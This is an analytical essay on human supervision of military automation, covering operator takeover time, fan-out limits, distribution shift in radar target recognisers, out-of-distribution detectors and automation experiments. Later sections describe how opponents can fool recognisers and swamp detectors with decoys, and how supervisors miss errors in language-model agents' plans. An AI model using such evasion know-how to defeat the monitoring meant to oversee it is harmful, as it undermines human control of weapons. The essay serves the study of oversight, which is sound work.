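The US Air Force report attributes lost situation awareness to displays that give too little feedback, to falling vigilance, and to the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. It says people are slow to detect a problem and then slow to diagnose it. Lecture slides hosted by NASA make the same distinction, which is useful because a remedy may shorten only one of the two delays. A loud alarm can attract attention without explaining the problem, and an on-screen explanation helps only once the operator looks at it.

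The evidence that situation awareness affects performance is substantial but disputed. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. The count excludes any studies that looked for the link and failed to find it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, note that researchers disagree about the correlation, and that the questions used to measure situation awareness may disturb the task or change people's behaviour.

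A person can also follow events outside the machine but misunderstand what the machine is doing. The US Air Force report describes pilots who were wrong about which mode their automation was in, even while paying attention to it, and highly trained pilots who didn't fully understand all the modes of their navigation and guidance systems. An operator who believes a Patriot battery is in semi-automatic mode may wait for more information, but if the battery is actually in automatic mode, waiting allows it to fire.

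Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. An autopilot, for example, might keep an aircraft level despite a growing imbalance until the autopilot can no longer correct for it. The pilot then takes over an aircraft that has seemed normal throughout and is suddenly hard to control. Bainbridge therefore argues that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gradually, although engineers often regard gradual failure as a strength.

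Retraining a learned system may also leave operators with an outdated picture of how it behaves. An operator may have learned over several months which vehicles a recogniser confuses. If engineers then retrain the recogniser, that knowledge may become misleading.

### Loss of skill

Without practice, skill fades too, though usually more slowly than vigilance, which can fall within a single shift. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant from one setting to another. Experienced operators did this smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced operators overshot the target and then overcorrected. She argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly judgements of when and how strongly to act, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may behave like an inexperienced one.

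Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the results. If the process responds badly, either the machine is still faulty or the operator has misjudged the correction, and it takes time to work out which.

Mental skills fade as well. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once controlled them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Hawley and colleagues had a similar concern about air defence and added that automation can also weaken teamwork by giving crew members fewer reasons to talk to each other.

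Bainbridge recommends practice in a simulator, but she points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. This is a serious limit for systems that meet unfamiliar inputs, because instructors can teach only general strategies for handling surprises. She also suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

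### The time budget

None of this amounts to a theory that can predict how long a given crew will take to regain control. Hawley and colleagues described many of the field's conclusions about automation as rules of thumb, and found little agreement on any framework general enough to guide design or training. A simple model can still show what has to happen for a takeover to succeed:

time to notice + time to rebuild the picture + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget.

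In an invented case, an air-defence battery in automatic mode wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile and will fire 25 seconds later. For the first 10 seconds, the display gives no reason to doubt the classification. Then the track slows down in a way that a missile would not. The time budget is therefore 15 seconds, counted from the first sign of the error. The table compares an operator who has been following the track with one who has not.

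| Step | Engaged operator | Detached operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change in speed | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Rebuild the picture | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Decide to stop the engagement | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Act | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total | 11 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Finished, counted from the wrong classification | 21 seconds | 30 seconds |

The engaged operator stops the launch with 4 seconds to spare. The detached operator decides and acts just as quickly, but finishes 5 seconds after the missile launches. Delaying the launch by 5 seconds would give the detached operator just enough time to save the aircraft, but the same delay could be fatal if the track really were a missile. An earlier warning avoids that trade-off if something in the data distinguishes the aircraft from a missile earlier.

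Even when the average takeover time is shorter than the budget, many takeovers can still be too slow. Suppose training reduces the detached operator's average from 20 seconds to 14, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, about 40% of takeovers will still exceed the 15-second budget. A planner needs to know how long the slow takeovers take and what share of failures the armed force will accept.

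The time available in this example is close to a published figure for Patriot. Cummings and colleagues write that in automatic mode, operators have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They judge this too short to sort out false radar targets and establish by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

The inequality treats the steps as a sequence, but in practice they can overlap, and an operator may begin to act before fully understanding the situation. Automation bias may also lengthen the decision or lead the operator to the wrong one. Bainbridge notes that highly practised responses can "buy time", as when a crew first stops all firing and then works out which track is wrong. This requires frequent practice and a response that is safe for every likely cause, and ceasing fire is not safe if a real missile is approaching.

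Some failures leave the operator no time to take over. If a recogniser gives a wrong label with high confidence, an operator with no other information may have no usable sign of the error before the weapon fires. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that nobody should build the process. The National Academies accept that people overseeing very fast AI operations can't be expected to intervene before errors occur. Those people may still be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards, which could prevent a second wrong engagement.

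### One person and several vehicles

The time budget becomes tighter when one person supervises several vehicles. Researchers who study the control of robots use a simple model called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can manage. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. The model is

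fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose each drone can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. The fan-out is (50 + 10) / 10, or six. The operator spends 10 seconds on each of six drones in turn and gets back to the first one 50 seconds after leaving it.

Now suppose the drones fly into fog unlike anything in their training data, and each can work alone for only 10 seconds. The fan-out falls to 20 / 10, or two. All six drones are in the same fog, so the operator can look after two and must leave four unattended. If the operator instead keeps visiting all six in turn, each drone spends 40 seconds of every minute without the attention it needs, so four drones still lack it at any moment, on average.

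The usual reason for giving one person several vehicles is that the vehicles seldom need help at the same time. Suppose each of six drones needs help 2% of the time. If their problems are independent, two or more need help at once only about 0.6% of the time, and all six almost never do. If their problems instead share one cause, such as fog or a new type of decoy, all six need help together 2% of the time. The average workload is the same in both cases, but when all six need help together and each takes 10 seconds, the last one waits 50 seconds before the operator looks at it.

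The simplest measure of fan-out probably overestimates how many vehicles one person can handle, because it leaves out the time the operator needs to understand a vehicle's situation again after switching to it. If this adds 5 seconds to each visit, the fan-out falls from six to four in clear weather and from two to one in fog. Unfamiliar conditions could also make each problem harder to solve, which would lengthen the visits further. A drone that can circle safely while it waits may lose only time, but leaving four drones unattended is much more dangerous if they continue to select and attack targets.

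Experiments support a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, but not these particular numbers. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles had significantly worse performance and situation awareness with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace of work. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues caution that these results are narrow. The missile simulation varied the number of missiles and the pace of work, so it doesn't test what happens when one change in conditions suddenly shortens every vehicle's neglect time.

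Recent proposals, such as the "agentic warfare" that Scale AI promotes, would extend this kind of supervision to language-model agents. A staff officer might supervise one agent that summarises intelligence, another that plans routes and a third that allocates drones. These concepts are untested, and fan-out may not describe them well. A supervisor can see a drone drift off course, but an agent can produce a plausible plan based on a mistake it made several steps earlier. Agents built on the same underlying model may also make the same mistake.

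*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and adds five new ironies, including the difficulty people have in understanding AI systems and adapting to them. The paper gives designers a reason for caution but no figures. To apply the fan-out model, designers would need to measure how long an agent can safely work without attention and how long an officer takes to find an error in its plan, including in situations unlike its training conditions.

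## Tests of recognition systems and of detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A recogniser may lose a little of its accuracy in new conditions or nearly all of it, and only testing can show how much. Many of the open tests use synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into an image of the ground and works at night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognisers on MSTAR, a public American collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. The best networks now label about 99% of its test images correctly. But most of the public images come from one location, and in the standard test the radar's downward angle changes only from 17° in training to 15° in testing.

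### Radar images in new scenes

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much such scores depend on the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the centre of each MSTAR image, including the vehicle, then trained and tested a modern network on the 16-pixel-wide strip of ground left around the edge. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Radar researchers had warned since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter, which a recogniser can learn instead of the vehicle.

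In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) released a much larger image collection to replace MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When training and test images came from the same mixture of scenes, Shaya's network scored 90.8% on whole images and 63.3% with the vehicle hidden, while guessing among the 40 types would score 2.5%. The collection also has an official test for a change of scene, in which engineers train a network on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then test it on images from factories, city streets and woodland.

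| What the network sees | Training scenes, images held back | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 percentage points, so the network was being misled there by the background, an incidental cue of the kind the theory describes. The gain is small beside the 74-point fall. Some ground was still visible, because the square that Shaya left uncovered was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fills about 45. The training images also had little variety, since only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appeared on bare soil and the other 29 appeared only on sandstone. The high scores on the training scenes may also overstate the network's ability because, as Shaya notes, pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost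 duplicates.

Shaya is the only author of this preprint, but the code is public, each result is an average over three training runs, and other networks perform about as badly. Published scores for comparable methods on the same change of scene range from 12.9% to 33.6%.

### Viewing angles and incomplete libraries

The pattern of radar echoes from a vehicle changes with how steeply the radar looks down at it. Shaya trained networks at some angles and tested them at others, always with 230 images of each vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Results at a 15° gap ranged from 37% to 73%, and networks trained only at other angles did worst at the steepest angle.

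Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one that divided its images between 15° and 30° scored 63.9%. An air force with a fixed number of reconnaissance flights might therefore do best to photograph vehicles from angles close to the one it expects to use. It may not be able to choose that angle in wartime, when enemy air defences restrict where its aircraft can fly. Adding images from other angles could still help, but the experiment did not test this because it held the total constant.

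Real image libraries are usually complete for some vehicles and incomplete for others. Shaya imitated this by giving most vehicle types training images at the test angle and leaving a few without. At a gap of 45°, the types without such images scored 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. The network assigned most of their images to types it had been trained on at the test angle, presumably because it had learned to associate that angle with those types.

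This result is a concern for an army because its library probably covers its own vehicles far better than an enemy's newest launcher. If military recognisers behave like Shaya's networks, completing the library for friendly vehicles could make the launcher harder to recognise, and the software could label it as friendly.

### Pretraining, language models and artificial images

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that had learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of them. SARATR-X and a network pretrained on ordinary photographs both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network 73.3%, so the specialised training had increased SARATR-X's reliance on the ground. In the new scenes, it scored 16.8%. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, it scored slightly higher than the same type of photograph-trained network,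 at 19.5% against 16.5%, so the ranking depends on details of training. Accuracy in new scenes was very low in both studies.

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, which lets them recognise objects from a written description. Shaya's early trials used features from two such models, CLIP and a radar version of it, without further training. These features did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) describes a test of nine CLIP models on 18 military vehicle types, from the T-72 to the Leopard 2, with parts of each vehicle artificially hidden in five ways. Hiding parts artificially isolates the effect of occlusion, which is rarely possible with battlefield photographs. However, the images came from public sources, and some may already have been among the vast numbers of web pictures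 used to train the models, which would make the test easier than one with unfamiliar vehicles.

Artificial changes can also be too mild. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) tested software for finding people from a rescue drone by drawing snowflakes over the images. A simple network's score fell from 73.1% to 58.2%. A more advanced design fell less, from 94.3% to 89.7%, but its error rate still nearly doubled, from 5.7% to 10.3%. Drawn snowflakes don't bury a vehicle or dim the light, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform on a winter battlefield.

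Because real images are scarce, many developers train on synthetic ones. Liu and colleagues warn that simulated radar images differ from measured ones in background clutter, grainy noise and how the target scatters the signal. A network can learn those differences as easily as it learns the ground around a vehicle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists the gap between simulation and reality as a cause of shift, along with changes in sensor, resolution and viewing angle, and notes that such changes can make different classes of target look more alike. Synthetic images can fill a gap in a library, but a high score on more synthetic images isn't evidence that they have.

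### The Air Force, Maven and DARPA cases

Armed forces rarely publish tests of this kind, so three American cases have become standard examples of brittleness. All three are thinly documented.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 2021) reports an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, of a test of an experimental program. The program had first worked with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data.

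The program's overconfidence is more worrying than its low accuracy. An operator who trusted the 90% confidence figure would expect 10 wrong labels in 100 and get about 75. But Simpson gave a rough figure in a speech, without saying how many images were tested, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Shaya's experiments have since shown that a change of angle alone can cause a similar loss of accuracy, at least on civilian vehicles, but they don't show which change caused the Air Force program to fail.

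The most quoted figures come from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven's software about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* repeats the 84% and 60% but applies them to "objects", and adds that the training data emphasised deserts. Both accounts rely on the news agency Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm the figures. Neither gives the number of images or the soldiers' own score in snow. If snow also made tanks harder for soldiers to identify, part of the software's drop in accuracy came from the harder task and only part from unfamiliar conditions.

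*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The software also struggled to recognize Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that engineers gathered new satellite images after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and retrained the models overnight. Figures from any one month may therefore have gone out of date quickly. She also says that automatic target recognition on new American attack drones "has not been successful", but attributes much of this to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to different aircraft.

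In one test on recorded video, Maven found a shepherd in less than a second, while an analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. Software with a low average score can still make useful detections like this one, if someone can tell them from its mistakes.

In the third case, people tried to fool the software. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from a 2023 book by Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed a robot with software to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree he had stripped and held in front of him.

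The eight attempts were not independent, since some Marines worked in pairs and all of them had spent a week with the machine. If they had been independent, this result would be compatible with a true detection rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do by 2023, and a model trained on far more varied images of people might well detect a person disguised as a tree. The speed of the Marines' adaptation remains more relevant, as it took a day and needed no knowledge of the software.

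### How detectors score an unfamiliar input

If engineers can't make a model accurate on every input, they can try to detect the inputs it can't handle reliably. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input, and inputs beyond a chosen threshold go to a person or trigger a fallback. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a car that reads European traffic signs to distinguish several gaps that such a detector might have to cover. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating envelope, while a rare European sign is inside it but appears in too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because developers tuned it for the best overall score. A detector that compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to catch this last gap if many training images showed the sign.

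The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. If sᵢ is the model's score for label i, the softmax confidence is

confidence = largest value of exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all labels. The detector raises an alarm when confidence is low. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already produced the scores, but confidence depends only on the differences between them. The energy score also uses their overall level:

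energy = −log Σ exp(sⱼ).

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. An invented recogniser with three labels illustrates the difference.

| Image | Scores for tank, lorry and launcher | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tank | 10, 4, 2 | 99.7% | −10.0 |
| Unfamiliar tractor | 4, −2, −4 | 99.7% | −4.0 |

The tractor's scores are each 6 lower than the tank's, so the gaps between scores, and therefore the confidence, are the same for both images. The energy score separates these two images, but it can fail on others. In the networks that Hein and colleagues analysed, the highest score can grow as an input moves away from the training data, and the energy score would then make a very strange input look very familiar.

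Another method looks at the features, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before it scores the labels. Engineers record the average features μ of each vehicle type and how the features vary, in a matrix Σ. The distance of a new image with features z from that type is

distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest type. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in a feature that normally varies little. Take two unrelated features with an average of 0 for tanks and typical deviations of 1 and 3. An image with features (1, 3) is at distance 1.4, while one with features (3, 1) is at distance 3.0, although both are equally far from the average on an ordinary ruler.

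Shaya's results suggest a weakness in this method for military use. If the features describe the ground more than the vehicle, the detector could miss a new enemy launcher on a familiar field and flag a well-known lorry in a new town, because the launcher would lie closer to the training data than the lorry. Ruling this out requires testing the detector on new vehicles in old scenes and old vehicles in new ones.

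Ensembles take a different approach. Engineers train several models that differ only in chance elements and check whether they agree. If H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ measures how undecided a set of probabilities is, a common measure is

disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities).

With two labels and two models, the result is about 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69, if one model gives "tank" 99% and the other gives "lorry" 99%. The result is 0 if both models give the same probabilities, whether they give each label 50% or give the same wrong label 99%.

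The networks trained by D'Amour and colleagues provide a rough test, on ordinary photographs, of using disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar inputs. Pairs of networks disagreed about twice as often on unusual images as on familiar ones, but an alarm triggered by any disagreement between two networks would miss about half of the unusual images and go off for a quarter of the familiar ones. More models and a finer measure of disagreement should improve on this, but they won't help when all the models have learned the same misleading cue, which could easily happen with networks trained on one set of radar images.

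### Limits on learning to detect the unfamiliar

Engineers train a detector on familiar inputs and hope it will catch unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when this hope has a mathematical basis. They call detection learnable if some training method is certain to approach the best detector available to it as it gets more familiar examples, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar input later appears.

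Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible in several settings. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A launcher under a tarpaulin may produce the same image as a familiar lorry, and the best way to treat that image depends on how often it comes from a launcher. A detector can't learn that frequency from pictures of lorries alone, however many it has. They also proved that the task can be impossible without overlap, when the family of possible detectors is limited and the unfamiliar inputs may lie almost anywhere outside the familiar ones.

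Their paper also shows that detection becomes learnable under certain restrictions on the distributions that the detector may face, and it argues that some practical problems meet these restrictions. A longer 2024 paper by many of the same researchers extended the analysis to the measures that experimenters commonly use, and again found some cases where detection is learnable and others where it isn't. The theorems therefore leave room for reliable detectors, but a claim of reliability has to rest on an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, and in war the opponent can influence those inputs.

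An unfamiliar region is often easier to detect than a single unfamiliar image. Suppose that snow shifts the detector's score by a fifth of its standard deviation. That is too little to notice in one image, but averaged over 1,000 independent images, the shift is more than six times the expected random error, and a simple statistical test would find it. An army entering a new theatre could run this test on images from its first reconnaissance flights, before relying on the recogniser. The test would not find a single unfamiliar vehicle among thousands of familiar ones.

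### The arithmetic of alarms

Detectors have the same problem with rare unfamiliar inputs that recognisers have with rare targets. A hypothetical detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm for 5% of familiar ones, which engineers would regard as good. The recogniser processes 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are unfamiliar.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 9.5 |
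| Familiar | 9,990 | 499.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 509 |

About 1 in 54 of the 509 alarms is real. An operator who needs 30 seconds to examine each one spends more than four hours finding nine or ten unfamiliar objects, and learns that alarms are almost always false.

Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but this also removes some real ones. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.1% lowers the share of unfamiliar inputs caught from 95% to about 58%. The operator then gets around 16 alarms, of which 6 are real, and 4 unfamiliar inputs pass without warning. Whether this is an improvement depends on what those four are and how the software labels them. Labelling an unfamiliar tractor as a lorry may not matter, but labelling an unfamiliar ambulance as a launcher does.

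Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25% if the two images were independent, and the operator would see about 34 alarms, 9 of them real. But successive images of the same object are seldom independent. A familiar lorry with an odd load, for example, sets off the detector twice for the same reason. A second sensor of another type, such as radar beside a camera, would come closer to an independent check.

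The balance of false and real alarms reverses when a system moves to a new region. If 3,000 of the 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the same detector raises 3,200 alarms, and 89% are real. But nearly a third of the work then goes back to people, and the force probably installed the recogniser because it had too few of them, so it would be unable to handle the inputs that the detector correctly flags.

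A detector for unfamiliar inputs is also a poor detector of errors. Suppose the recogniser in the original example is wrong on 1% of familiar inputs and half of the unfamiliar ones. It then makes about 100 errors on familiar inputs and 5 on unfamiliar ones. If the detector's false alarms are spread randomly across familiar inputs, it flags about 10 of these 105 errors. It would catch more if the familiar inputs that the recogniser gets wrong also tended to look unusual, which is plausible but needs testing for each system.

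Maven's early history shows how operators can respond to too many alerts. Manson, interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), describes the first software the programme sent to Somalia. It judged each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it was "picking up everything". The analysts soon stopped using it, and came back only after a colleague worked among them to adjust how it displayed its findings. The software later spotted a person in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. These alerts were about objects, not unfamiliar inputs, but analysts have the same limited attention for both.

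The review of Manson's book reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, the software still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 false alerts. Calculating what share of all alerts were correct would also require the number of correct detections.

### From a test to the next theatre

A test score supports a decision to use a weapon only with an argument that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) consider this argument the weakest part of the case for fielding AI agents, weaker than the evidence itself. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that a system can satisfy every procedural requirement without anyone having justified the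 inference from its behaviour in tests to its behaviour in the field. Part of the difficulty is specific to agents, which keep memories between tasks and so may change without a declared update. The review leaves out conventional recognisers, but Shaya's networks show the same gap, because their 96.8% score was accurate for sandstone and bare soil but did not establish how they would perform elsewhere.

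Planners also cannot use the loss measured in one place to estimate the loss in another. The fall from 70% to 30% between Afghanistan and the Philippines does not show how large the fall would be on the Baltic coast, where the background, vehicles and season would all be different. Testers can sample likely theatres in advance, but for an unsampled place they can only judge which tested place it most resembles.

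An opponent makes that judgement less secure. The Marines found their disguises in a day, and an opponent could also attack the detector. If it learned what sets off alarms, it could place 500 strange but harmless objects in view of the detector from the earlier example. This would add about 475 alarms to the original 509 at little expense, making the alarms that matter even harder to find. The opponent could also disguise a launcher as something ordinary enough to pass both the recogniser and the detector. Standard tests of detectors use a fixed set of unfamiliar images, so they don't measure how well a detector withstands either tactic.

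Armed forces may have better or worse results than these, but the figures they release mostly concern speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a detailed account of the platform that now displays Maven's detections, reports that the platform helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. It also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. It describes great improvement since then but gives no detection accuracy for any terrain, so outsiders can't compare today's software with the 60% and 30% reported in 2024.

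## Experiments on taking over after automation fails

When a recogniser fails in a new theatre, its operator has to notice the failure and then do the recogniser's work. Researchers can study both in a laboratory by having volunteers do a task with a machine's help, making the machine fail, and comparing these volunteers with others who had less help or none. Return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task by themselves after the machine fails. Researchers may measure it by how long people take to decide, how many decisions they get right, or how far a process drifts from its target.

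These experiments can isolate the effect of automation, but the sessions are short, and people who volunteer for a study of automation may well expect the automation to fail.

### Recovery after an automated adviser fails

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave volunteers a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying written rules. They varied how much control the volunteers kept. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with poor situation awareness, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. Reported workload did not differ significantly between levels of automation, so an easier job is unlikely to explain the slow decisions.

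*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested more levels of automation between manual control and full automation, using 30 volunteers and a task that kept changing as they worked. People recovered better from a failure when they had been carrying out the task themselves than when the machine had been doing it for them.

Difficulty returning to manual work may also appear only at the highest levels of automation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids for a supervisory control task with manual control. The aids improved performance on the main task and a secondary task, and reduced workload, but problems in returning to manual work emerged with the most highly automated aid.

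### How consistent the trade-off is

The 2014 review of the "lumberjack effect" combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The reviewers divided work into four stages. In air defence, these might be collecting radar tracks, classifying them, choosing which to engage and firing. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or leaves the person less to do within a stage.

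Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the reviewers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the arrangements by degree of automation and by how well people did, and compared the two rankings using a measure called Kendall's tau. Leaving out a correction for ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Four versions of a console with different degrees of automation can be compared in six pairs. If crews recover better with the more automated version in one pair and worse in the other five, τ is (1 − 5) / 6, or about −0.67. A τ of +1 would mean that crews always recovered better with more automation, and −1 that they always recovered worse. The reviewers then averaged τ across experiments.

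| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

If there were no ties, a τ of −0.34 would mean that the more automated arrangement had the worse recovery in about two pairs out of three. It doesn't measure how much worse the recovery was. An experiment could score −1 whether automation delayed recovery by half a second or half a minute.

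The reviewers considered the trade-off fairly conclusively confirmed, but the evidence is strong only for routine performance and weaker for recovery. Five of the nine experiments found worse recovery with more automation, three found practically no relation and one found the opposite. If automation had no effect on recovery, the chance of an average this low would be 3%. That figure comes from a one-tailed test, which looks only for harm. A two-tailed test, which also looks for improvement, would double it to about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

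Their main advice to designers concerns the step from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared automation on the two sides of this step, but only two, both from the same Berlin group, measured recovery. The average τ for recovery in those two was −0.90, which suggests that people should keep some part in choosing what to do. One is Manzey and colleagues' comparison of three aids. The other tested people by day and again at night, after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, the volunteers were more careful with the aid and less inclined to accept its mistakes, but they did worse on a secondary task and were at greater risk of trouble when they returned to manual work. In the other seven experiments that measured recovery, the average τ is only −0.17.

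Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The reviewers saw no sign that experts were exempt from the trade-off, but they had little evidence about experts. Only one of the nine experiments on recovery seems to have used professionals. That experiment, by Metzger and Parasuraman on air traffic control, found no relation between the degree of automation and recovery.

### Whether the trade-off holds in complex work

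Specialists disagree about how far these results extend beyond the laboratory. Kaber, who worked with Endsley on the scales of automation, worried that individual experiments gave inconsistent results and questioned how useful the scales were to designers. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could address some of these concerns.

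In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection. They accept that the 2014 review chose its experiments by reasonable criteria, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from interactions among many parts. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they observe.

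Their research on nuclear control-room work did not find the trade-off the review describes. Wickens and colleagues replied that the research was not an adequate test of that trade-off.

An adequate test would need at least two degrees of automation, a real loss of the automation's help, and measurements of performance before and after the loss. It would also need enough crews, and professional crews are scarce. If automation worsens recovery by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually regard as a medium effect, an experiment with 10 crews in each of two groups would detect this less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 64 crews in each group. Researchers need fewer crews if each one works with both degrees of automation, but a crew that has already seen one failure may expect the next. A finding of no effect among professionals can therefore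 mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect it.

The dispute matters for military use because an air-defence crew resembles both kinds of participant. Like reactor operators, its members train together on a complex system. But like many laboratory volunteers, they may have only seconds to act. Many faults in an industrial plant develop more slowly and fall under Bainbridge's exception for slow processes, so even a convincing result from a control room would not show what happens when an operator has 15 seconds.

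The experiments so far give good reason to expect that more automation can make recovery harder for people with little experience of a task. They don't reliably show how large the effect is, or whether more automation makes recovery harder or easier for trained crews.

### Tasks closer to military work

Two experiments in the 2014 review involved drones. In one, by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff, Air Force personnel who were new to the task planned drone routes. Their performance got worse as automation increased, even though nothing had broken down. In the other, by Cummings and Mitchell, one person supervised several drones, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on routine performance or situation awareness. Neither experiment measured recovery from a breakdown, but both give reason not to assume that the usual pattern holds for every military task.

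*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in a simulated weapon release task. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots made larger tracking errors in manual control than with either level of automation. But they responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the release decision than under full automation. The paper recommends that pilots keep this decision on grounds of performance alone.

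The pilots' fast responses while monitoring suggest that they were paying attention, but don't show how well they would recover after a failure. The pilots also relied on the computer to identify the target, and even an alert pilot who controls the trigger can fire at an object the computer has misidentified.

Loft, Tatasciore and colleagues have studied this kind of error in a simulated submarine. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants watched the positions and headings of nearby vessels, classified each vessel, marked where it would come closest to the submarine, and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, a second received recommended classifications, and a third had software that classified the vessels itself. Late in the task, the software began to recommend or make wrong classifications. It kept running and reported no fault, so the experiment is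 a better model of a recogniser in unfamiliar conditions than one in which the software stops completely.

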